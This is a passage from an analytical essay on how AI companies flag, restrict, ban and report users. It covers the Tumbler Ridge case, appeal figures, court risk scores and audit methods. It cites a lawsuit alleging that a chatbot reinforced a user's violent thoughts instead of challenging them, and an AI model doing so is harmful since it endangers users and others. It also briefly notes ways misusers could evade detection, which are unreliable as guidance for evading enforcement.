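| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 21% |

The score's sensitivity has fallen sharply, but the service has half as many misusers as before. A company that looked only at sensitivity would miss this benefit. The false positive rate has also halved, but only because half of the innocent users who were wrongly flagged are no longer on the service. The score is no fairer to innocent users than it was before.

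Account records alone can't reliably distinguish between these responses. An inactive account may belong to a misuser who gave up, a misuser who switched to a local model, or a security teacher who got tired of being blocked. A company could learn more by introducing restrictions for a randomly chosen half of its users first. It could then compare how many users in each half leave and how much misuse random audits find among those who stay. This would show how the restrictions affect departures and misuse on the service, but not what people do elsewhere after they leave.

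## What providers do with a flagged account

Depending on what the company does next, the consequences for a wrongly flagged user can range from one unhelpful answer to a visit from the police.

The mildest response changes only what the model will say. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter refusals for GPT-6 Astra users flagged as potentially high risk. These users keep their accounts and can still use the model for everything else. ChatGPT is also due to become more cautious when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't defined those signs, and that it plans to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats contain no warning signs.

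A company can also pass a request to a weaker model. OpenAI tells users of its security programme that they may see a message saying a request went to a "fallback model" to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. Users who see this message know why the answer got worse, but someone who gets more cautious answers from Astra may never learn that the model would have helped another user with the same question.

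OpenAI deals more severely with developers who connect their own programs to its models through its API. If their traffic exceeds a threshold for suspicious hacking activity, OpenAI may suspend their access for seven days to its models with strong hacking abilities. It also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers for whom it has agreed by contract to store nothing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting another person. If it ends several, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. This rule could also affect a crime novelist who keeps returning to the same fictional murder. OpenAI takes similar steps against users who seek sexual images of children. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) lists a warning, a temporary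 suspension and permanent removal.

When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Telling a parent is less drastic than telling the police, though it could harm a teenager who has been writing about violence at home.

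Mild sanctions can do a lot of harm in total, because companies have less reason to be careful with them. If a ban hurts an innocent user 100 times as much as a week of refusals, but a company imposes the refusals on 200 times as many innocent users, the refusals do twice as much harm overall.

### When one user's flag cuts off everyone

Under OpenAI's API rules, people who did nothing to trigger a flag can also lose access. If a business attaches an identifier to each of its app's users, OpenAI can restrict only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation.

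Suppose an app has 1,000 innocent users, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of wrongly triggering a restriction. With user identifiers, an average of one user a month loses access. Without them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person triggers the restriction and all 1,000 lose access, an average of 632 people a month. The real figure could be higher, because the users' combined traffic may cross the threshold even if no single user's traffic would.

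OpenAI has a reason to keep the power to suspend a whole organisation, because a business run by criminals could give every request a new identifier so that no single user looked suspicious. This power also encourages honest businesses to supply identifiers. But an app's users don't decide whether its developer supplies identifiers, and most have probably never heard of them.

### Proving that you can be trusted

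A company that scores accounts trusts each user until it finds evidence against them. Under a trusted access programme, the company withholds a capability until the user provides evidence that they can be trusted with it.

Anthropic explained the need for such evidence when it redeployed its Fable 5 model. Penetration testers and criminals both break into systems and write attack code, and Anthropic thinks the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore planned to block these requests for everyone until it could limit access to "known good actors". It also blocks a large share of less risky requests as a safety margin. Unlike a risk score, a general block has the advantage that it doesn't involve accusing anyone, but it takes useful tools away from every defender.

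OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual applicants must have a paid plan, extra login protection and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. The work must concern systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

Most of these requirements verify a user's identity and make the account hard to steal, but they reveal little about what the user intends. A criminal with a passport and a security key could meet them, though his name would then be tied to whatever he did next. That link probably deters some people, and it helps investigators afterwards.

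The effect of verification depends on how many honest users can pass it. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who do security work are misusers, and that 60 per cent of legitimate users and 10 per cent of misusers gain approval. About 0.3 per cent of approved users are then misusers, compared with 4.4 per cent of those without approval. A company might therefore treat unverified users as suspicious, even though more than 95 per cent of them are innocent.

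OpenAI turns down applicants whose documents show they are under 18, so a 17-year-old who enters hacking competitions can't qualify. It doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Employees whose company manages their accounts can't turn on the required login protection and need their employer to apply separately. If someone fails verification and remains ineligible, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks.

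People can lose approval for reasons unrelated to misuse. An individual who no longer has a qualifying security key registered may have to verify his identity again and reapply. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. It told those users to reapply but didn't promise to approve them. Approved users still encounter refusals, and Blue approval doesn't reduce them on Astra, which requires the Red tier.

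### Reporting users to the police

If a flagged account shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI's reviewers refer it for deeper investigation, and staff assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must be both, so a believable plan for next year would not meet the test, and neither would an attack announced for tonight by someone who obviously can't carry it out.

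On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred about one in a million, or fewer, and is plainly not reporting everyone who writes about violence. But a company can be very selective and still choose badly, and the total does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

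OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other, according to Rijo, was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. Over a period of two months he allegedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI reported him before the quarter that its figure covers.

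If the man meant what he wrote, the referral may have saved a child's life. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because a sentence that looks like a plan may be an answer to the model's own suggestion, and nobody can tell without seeing both sides of the conversation. The case also shows that OpenAI can't control how severe this sanction is, because it chooses only whether to make a report, and the police decide whether to phone someone, visit him or lock him up.

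### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened another.

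OpenAI was already telling the public that such cases might go to the police. The Stack quoted its statement, from around the end of August 2025, that a small team with authority to act would review the conversations of users who were planning to harm others.

On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at the school in Tumbler Ridge. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported that 27 people were wounded.

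On 21 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the account but not referred it to police. Five days later, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referrals. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* says the company had made the change "several months ago" but didn't answer questions about exactly when.

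Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who had been at the school filed complaints in September. The later complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

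The dispute affects how to prevent a repetition. If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers applied too strict a rule, and a looser one would have helped. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and somebody else stopped them. A looser rule wouldn't fix that, but giving the reviewers the final decision might.

In its own lawsuit, filed in California on 21 September, British Columbia goes further and asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Whether it could have depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they would have done about it over the following eight months. The coroner's inquest may help to answer this, because it will examine how the shooter got the weapons, what mental health services were available, and what part AI played (JURIST, *British Columbia chief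 coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

Even if a call would have worked, this case can't determine where the threshold for referral should be, because the shooting doesn't show how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. If 500 accounts a year looked as worrying to reviewers as this one did, and one of their owners went on to kill somebody, a rule loose enough to refer that person's account would also refer the other 499. If there were only five such accounts, hardly anyone would object to referring them all.

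People who read the log today also know how the case ended, so details that seemed ambiguous in 2025 now look like obvious warnings. The pressure is mostly to lower the reporting threshold, because a killing by a user whom OpenAI didn't report is a strong argument for doing so, while a police visit to a harmless teenager seldom makes the news. OpenAI would learn more by asking the police what they found after each of its 200 referrals and by following up cases its reviewers decided not to refer.

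This doesn't show that the old rule was right, and OpenAI had good reason to loosen it. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, concluded instead that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and that all of them should meet the same national minimum. Legislators would then set the minimum, but they would need the same missing evidence to set it well.

Others doubt that reporting should be the main response. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for openness about how companies handle these cases. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would have companies watch and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and that it works only once harm is close. It would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. One of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits also criticizes design, alleging that OpenAI built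 GPT-4o to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them (Michigan Public, 2026). Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would at least let outsiders debate the actual rule, because it would make chatbot companies disclose their reporting thresholds (Digital Watch, *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*).

### What officials do with a score

OpenAI relies on trained reviewers to catch the mistakes of its automated systems. Courts have relied on judges in the same way, and researchers have studied what judges do when they receive a risk score.

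Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and judges returned to their earlier habits over time. More defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. The score had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for different trends across regions.

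*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) examines who benefited from the Kentucky reform, which made release without a money payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default, and they did so more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more closely, but a gap also appeared among defendants who faced the same judge. Because of this selective override, in which officials depart from the score more often for some groups than for others, a score that treats two groups identically could still lead to unequal decisions.

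In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment for each case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that showing the judge the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were tentative signs that it led to less harsh decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated risky.

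Officials often ignore scores, but they can also trust them too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task. Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events the computer didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

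A reviewer at an AI company could make both errors. He may overlook a dangerous conversation because the account has a low score, or confirm a ban because the score is high and the log is 400 messages long. His incentives probably matter too. In a later paper on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, apparently because it protected them from blame if the defendant later committed a crime. After Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer who clears a high-scoring account has no such protection.

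Human review can work well when reviewers have information that the score doesn't reflect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which calls about possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's description and the family's records. An AI company's reviewer who sees only the messages that produced the score has no such additional information.

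### Chicago's list

Scores can also cause trouble when the people who receive them have no instructions for using them. In 2013 the Chicago police used records of arrests, and of who had been arrested together, to put 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence on a Strategic Subject List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

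The police meant the list to help prevent violence, but commanders had little guidance on how to do that. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers instead used it to find suspects after shootings. The researchers couldn't tell from the arrests alone whether the list helped officers find guilty people they would otherwise have missed or simply directed them to the people on it. The list did not measurably protect those people.

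A company could repeat this mistake internally. Its safety team might score accounts to decide which ones to read first, and another team might later use those scores to decide whose appeals to take seriously. A rough guide for reviewers would then be used as evidence against the user. To prevent this, the company has to decide in advance what staff may do on the basis of each score, and for how long.

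### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan acted on automated suspicions without proper review. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraudulent unemployment claims by comparing claims with what employers reported paying. If the figures didn't match, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

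Many mismatches had innocent explanations. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the system could spread them evenly across every week of that quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job and then claimed benefits would appear to be earning about $460 a week while claiming. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

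In 2017 the agency published the results of its own review of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages imply about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud. An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated cases put the error rate higher, at 93 per cent.

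The second row should worry AI companies more than the first. They can truthfully say that people review their most serious decisions. Michigan could say the same of more than a third of its fraud findings, and nearly half of those were wrong. That error rate is lower than the first row's, but this doesn't prove that the employees helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. The employees needed time, the claimant's side of the story and the authority to reject the computer's conclusion.

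Michigan also treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt. An AI company would do the same if it banned every flagged user who didn't answer an email within a week. This would ban innocent users who were on holiday as well as scammers.

### How much evidence each action needs

A ban needs stronger evidence than a review, as the comparison of their consequences showed. The table lists a suggested minimum level of evidence for each action. These minimums are judgements based on how often such scores are wrong, not findings from any study.

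| Action | What an innocent user loses | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers on one subject | Some useful help | A recent pattern more common among misusers, even if most flagged users are innocent |
| A weaker model, or a week without hacking abilities | Work that may be urgent | The same pattern, plus a second check that uses new information where the user can supply it |
| A paused account | Everything, including unrelated work | Repeated conduct that a person has read in context |
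| A ban | Access, saved work and perhaps future accounts | A specific violation that a reviewer can point to |
| A report to the police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | The user's own words or acts, read in full, that suggest a real danger to someone |

A high score alone supports only the first action. A company can treat it as a reason to look for the other kinds of evidence, but not as a substitute for them. The mildest restriction should also expire unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Otherwise a student who spent one term on network security could still be getting worse answers years later.

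Confirmed child abuse images or control of an active attack server can justify an immediate ban, without the milder steps. In an emergency, a company may have to block an account before anyone has finished reading the log. It can suspend the account briefly until a reviewer either restores or bans it.

A ban responds to a past violation, while a police referral is meant to prevent harm. A referral is therefore not simply the next step after a ban, and a user can warrant either one without the other. Someone in a crisis, for example, may need urgent help without having broken any rule. Because a death can't be undone, a company may reasonably report a user when it thinks an attack is possible but unlikely. It should then send the police the whole relevant exchange, including what the model wrote, and tell them plainly how unsure it is.

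## How a provider can measure its wrongful flags

To judge whether it demands enough evidence before banning people, a company needs to know how often its bans are wrong. The closest public evidence of that rate comes from appeals. From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds figures for the half-years before and after, taken from Anthropic's February 2025 report and its August 2025 and July 2026 updates.

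| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per ban | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's false positive rate is the share of innocent users it bans, and it can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't show how many users are innocent. The last column also isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because people who appeal aren't typical of the people Anthropic bans. A spammer who opens a thousand accounts with a script is unlikely to appeal every ban. An innocent user may not appeal either if a competitor's chatbot meets their needs. And a reviewer who reads the same log the classifier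 used may make the same mistake and reject a valid appeal.

The trend is no easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or undone one large error. It may also be counting more kinds of ban, since its 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy, while its 2026 reports also mention violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

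新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason. The low success rate of appeals could mean that appealing is almost useless, as the article concludes, or that nearly all the bans were correct.

### From appeals to wrongful bans

A provider's estimate of its wrongful bans depends mostly on what it assumes about the banned users who didn't appeal. It could assume that all of them broke the rules, or that they were innocent as often as those who appealed.

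| Wrongful bans if those who didn't appeal were | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| never innocent | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| innocent as often as those who appealed | 47,000 | 1.2 million |

The two estimates for late 2025 differ by a factor of 28, and both assume that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. More generally, if a share *a* of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers recognise a share *d* of those users as innocent, then

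wrongful bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *d*)

If 30 per cent of the wrongly banned users appealed in late 2025 and reviewers recognised half of those appeals as valid, Anthropic wrongly banned about 11,000 accounts.

The first assumption is surely too optimistic, since some innocent people give up. The second is probably too pessimistic if most of the bans hit automated accounts, whose owners can just open new ones. Anthropic's published figures don't narrow the range further.

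### Faults that validation would miss

Some wrongful flags never lead to an appeal because the user doesn't know about them. In February 2026, a software fault caused OpenAI to flag some users for hacking-related abuse by mistake. At the time, OpenAI was sending requests from flagged users of GPT-5.3-Codex, its newest coding model, to an older model. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user describes noticing that the model had become slower and felt different, then turning on the program's logs and finding that GPT-5.2 was answering.

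The post doesn't establish that the fault was responsible in this case, but it shows how hard such a restriction is to notice. OpenAI planned to start notifying people it had rerouted, according to a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its forum. Until it did, someone who never opened the logs would not have known there was a decision to appeal.

A fault on 5 June was more visible. OpenAI announced that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but did not give the cause or the number of accounts. According to the timeline in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), OpenAI declared its services recovered within three hours, then found more affected users about five hours later. Later that month, OpenAI found that its abuse and fraud systems were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts" that used Codex.

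Validating a risk score wouldn't reveal mistakes like these. A company usually validates a score by running it on recorded accounts and comparing the results with known outcomes. That doesn't test the software that collects the signals or carries out the suspensions, so a company can still suspend innocent people even if its score is excellent.

The way a provider corrects a mistaken mass suspension can also distort its appeal figures. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claims that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed but wouldn't reopen appeals it had already rejected. OpenAI replied that this user's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had manually reviewed the ban. If the user is right about the restorations, the bans OpenAI reversed wouldn't count as successful appeals, and innocent people whose early appeals were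 rejected would count as correctly banned.

The speed of some rejections is another reason to doubt that a failed appeal shows the ban was correct. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a forum thread about bans in late June, one user reports a rejection within ten minutes. OpenAI restored the account of another user in the thread, admitting by email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella describes a ban on 5 June, an automated rejection and a later review that upheld the ban without explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether rvarella was banned because of the fault or for breaking a rule.

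### Auditing a random sample of bans

A company can replace these guesses with a fairly small audit. If Anthropic drew 1,000 of its 1.45 million bans from late 2025 at random and careful reviewers found 33 of them wrong, it would estimate that 3.3 per cent of the bans were wrongful, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 4.6 per cent, or 34,000 to 67,000 accounts. At an hour per account, the review would take one person about six months. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so 1,000 reviews would work about as well for the 11.4 million bans of early 2026.

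The reviewers should be people who took no part in the original decisions, and they shouldn't see the score or know which accounts the company banned. The company should mix in accounts it left open, because reviewers who see only bans can guess the expected answer. A second reviewer should judge some of the same cases independently. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Auditing them with another version of Claude could therefore repeat their mistakes.

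Some logs won't show whether a ban was wrong, as with the researcher who studied his own television. Reviewers need to be able to answer "can't tell", and the company should then ask the user for evidence. If 30 bans in 1,000 are clearly wrong and another 100 remain uncertain, the company should report that between 3 and 13 per cent were wrong.

An overall error rate can hide errors in the most serious cases. A provider might ban 1.4 million automated spam accounts, 0.1 per cent of them wrongly, and 50,000 accounts for hacking or violence, 20 per cent of them wrongly. Its overall error rate would be 0.8 per cent, even though it had wrongly accused 10,000 people of hacking or violence. Banning another ten million spam accounts with the same 0.1 per cent error rate would lower the overall rate to about 0.2 per cent without helping any of those 10,000 people.

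The company therefore needs a separate sample for each type of violation. Anthropic already publishes a similar breakdown for child safety. Of the 15,079 reports it made to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching the digital fingerprints of known images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to detect new ones. Readers can see how many reports rest on a fingerprint match, which is firmer evidence. Anthropic could divide its bans in the same way.

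### Test accounts and the rule of three

A company can also create accounts whose users it knows to be innocent. It could pay people to use the service as a security teacher, a recruiter, a crime novelist or a traveller on a VPN would, without telling the enforcement team which accounts are theirs. The accounts should go through the ordinary sign-up and payment systems, so that a mistake at any stage can affect them.

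If none of the test accounts gets a flag, the false positive rate may still not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a company tests 3,000 innocent accounts and wrongly flags none, it can be 95 per cent confident, by the statistical rule of three, that its rate of wrongful flags is below about 0.1 per cent. On a service with 100 million innocent users, a rate of 0.1 per cent could still mean 100,000 wrongful flags.

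The rule applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 3,000 test accounts write in Hindi, finding no wrongful flags among those 30 shows only that the wrongful-flag rate for Hindi speakers is below about 10 per cent. To get the same assurance for ten groups as for one, the company needs ten times as many test accounts.

Test accounts are particularly good at detecting faults like OpenAI's. If a fault wrongly suspends 1 per cent of users, a company with 300 test accounts has a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is suspended, and it can learn this within minutes instead of waiting for complaints. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would probably miss all 300, but a sudden jump in the number of bans might reveal it.

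Paid testers may behave more cautiously than real users, or may not reproduce the odd habits that lead to false flags, so their results should supplement the audit of real bans, not replace it.

### Why missed misuse is harder to count

Wrongful flags are relatively easy to measure because they are all among the flagged accounts. In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, the company flags about a million, and by checking a sample of 1,000 of those it would find that nearly all are innocent. It can then divide its estimate of wrongful flags by the number of innocent users to get the share of innocent users it flags. The company doesn't know exactly how many users are innocent, but when misuse is rare, that number is very close to the total number of users.

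In the example, the 1,000 missed misusers are scattered among about 99 million unflagged accounts. A company that reviewed 3,000 of those accounts would almost certainly find none, and by the rule of three it could conclude only that it had missed fewer than about 99,000 misusers. Since it has flagged 9,000 misusers, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 8 to 100 per cent.

To estimate the number of missed misusers to within 50 per cent, a provider would have to find about 15 of them, which means reviewing about 1.5 million accounts. At ten minutes each, that is a year's work for more than 130 people. The reviewers' errors would also make the estimate far too high. If they wrongly judged one innocent user in 1,000 to be a misuser, they would report about 1,500 misusers, of whom only about 15 were real.

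Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) shows how few cases even a large sample can contain. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 per cent broke its rules on election integrity. If that rate applies to the whole sample, that is about five conversations. Because of chance variation, a count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from about two to 12. The count also leaves out any violations the analysis missed.

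The company can review more accounts just below the threshold, where missed misusers are probably more common, and adjust the results for each account's chance of selection. It still needs to review some low-scoring accounts, because a careful misuser may have a low score.

A provider can also check its score against misusers whom others have identified. If police, victims and other companies identify 50 misusers and the score had already flagged 30, it detected 60 per cent of that group, with a confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. But people whom outsiders catch may be unusually careless, and if so, the score does worse on the rest. Tests with red-team accounts have a similar weakness, because they measure detection only of the tricks the testers thought of.

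### What courts and child-welfare agencies have to show

Public agencies that score people face stricter requirements. A California law passed in 2019 requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years and publish the validation studies. Researchers checked Allegheny County's child-welfare score against hospital records of children's injuries. This was a valuable test because the county's caseworkers didn't decide what the hospitals recorded.

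Studies of court tools have the weaknesses described earlier, poor calibration and reliance on arrests, but they give outsiders a figure to dispute, which AI companies seldom do.

OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Even if that is true, the burden on security workers could be large. If legitimate security work makes up 2 per cent of traffic, and the safeguards interrupt 0.5 per cent of traffic, all of it from that work, they interrupt a quarter of legitimate security work.

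The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Anthropic's overview of its report under the act describes its classifiers but gives no error rates. Those figures go in separate templates, which the company says don't always suit a service like Claude. The report covers only the features of Claude that fall under the act.

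Anthropic estimated in its stock market filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It should therefore also be able to estimate how many of the users it bans are innocent.

### Privacy and evasion

Audits require people to read private conversations, including those of users nobody suspects. This is a strong objection to reading 1.5 million unflagged accounts to find missed misusers. It is a much weaker objection to auditing 1,000 bans, because the company has already judged those users on what they wrote, and a second review may restore their accounts. The company can use volunteers and paid testers for the unflagged accounts in a blind review. It has to keep the logs of banned accounts until the audit is over, so it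 should limit who can open the logs and should delete them afterwards.

Business customers who keep their own data could do the review themselves and report only how many flags were wrong. A customer might report a correct flag as wrong to avoid embarrassment, but an outside auditor could check a few cases with the customer's permission.

Companies may also worry about helping people evade detection, and publishing detection rates could do that. A swindler who learns that a company misses most romance scams but few fake invoices knows which to try. The company could show these rates only to an independent auditor, who can confirm that it measured them properly. It could still publish its rate of wrongful bans for each type of violation, because knowing that 3 per cent of bans for hacking are wrong wouldn't help a hacker avoid one.

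## Notice, appeal and the right to act on a prediction

Even if only 3 per cent of a company's bans for hacking are wrong, each wrongly banned user needs to find out what the company thinks he did and show that it is mistaken. A user has a more basic complaint if the company restricts him because many similar accounts belonged to misusers, since it is then holding other people's conduct against him.

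### Judging one person by what others did

The legal scholar Barbara Underwood examined this complaint in 1979. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, quotes her view that predictions threaten a person's autonomy most when they use factors "beyond the individual's control". The number of swindlers in a user's country is such a factor, unlike his own requests for malware.

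Philosophers often approach the problem through the gatecrasher puzzle, which *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* traces to a 1977 book by L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator at random, with no evidence beyond these numbers. The chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1 per cent, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. The same argument would work against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

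The difficulty remains even when the probability is higher. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) discusses a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody knows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Many people would still refuse to convict any of them on that figure alone, though they might convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 99 per cent of the time.

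One explanation is that the figure doesn't depend on what the accused prisoner did. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call a belief sensitive when we probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. An eyewitness probably wouldn't have named a prisoner who stayed out of the attack, but the 99 per cent figure applies to an innocent prisoner too. Enoch and his colleagues think this matters mainly because of incentives. A prisoner has less reason to stay out of an attack if he knows that a court will convict everyone in the yard.

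By this test, a country's fraud rate is poor evidence against a particular user, because the rate would be the same if he were honest. A user's own messages can also fail the test, because a network security student might ask the same four questions about routers that an intruder would.

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different test, which Ross describes in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. The test is whether a mistake would need a special explanation. If someone asks a chatbot how to extort a particular hospital but means no harm, there must be some reason, such as a stolen password or a novel in progress. No such explanation is needed when someone who uses a VPN turns out to be honest. Smith's test may be too strict for courts, since it would also rule out convicting someone on DNA evidence alone, but it is still a good one for a reviewer to apply before banning anyone.

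Critics of the objection reply that all evidence relies on generalisations. Anyone who believes an eyewitness relies on how often eyewitnesses are right. Chiao compares a judge who refuses bail because of a risk tool with one who refuses it because the defendant has no steady job, uses drugs and makes a bad impression in court. The second judge also generalises from other defendants, but nobody has tested his generalisations. A reviewer at an AI company who finds a conversation suspicious is also relying on untested generalisations.

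Human reviewers also judge people by what others did, but that doesn't make every generalisation equally fair. Jorgensen would allow statistical predictions in criminal justice only if people can find out which facts count against them and can choose to avoid them. Any burdens that people can't avoid must also fall fairly or bring greater benefits to the same people. Jorgensen thinks these conditions rule out the most common uses of risk tools for bail and street crime, but might allow their use against white-collar crime. By the same standard, an AI company could count requests for attack code under a published rule, but shouldn't raise a user's score because of where he lives.

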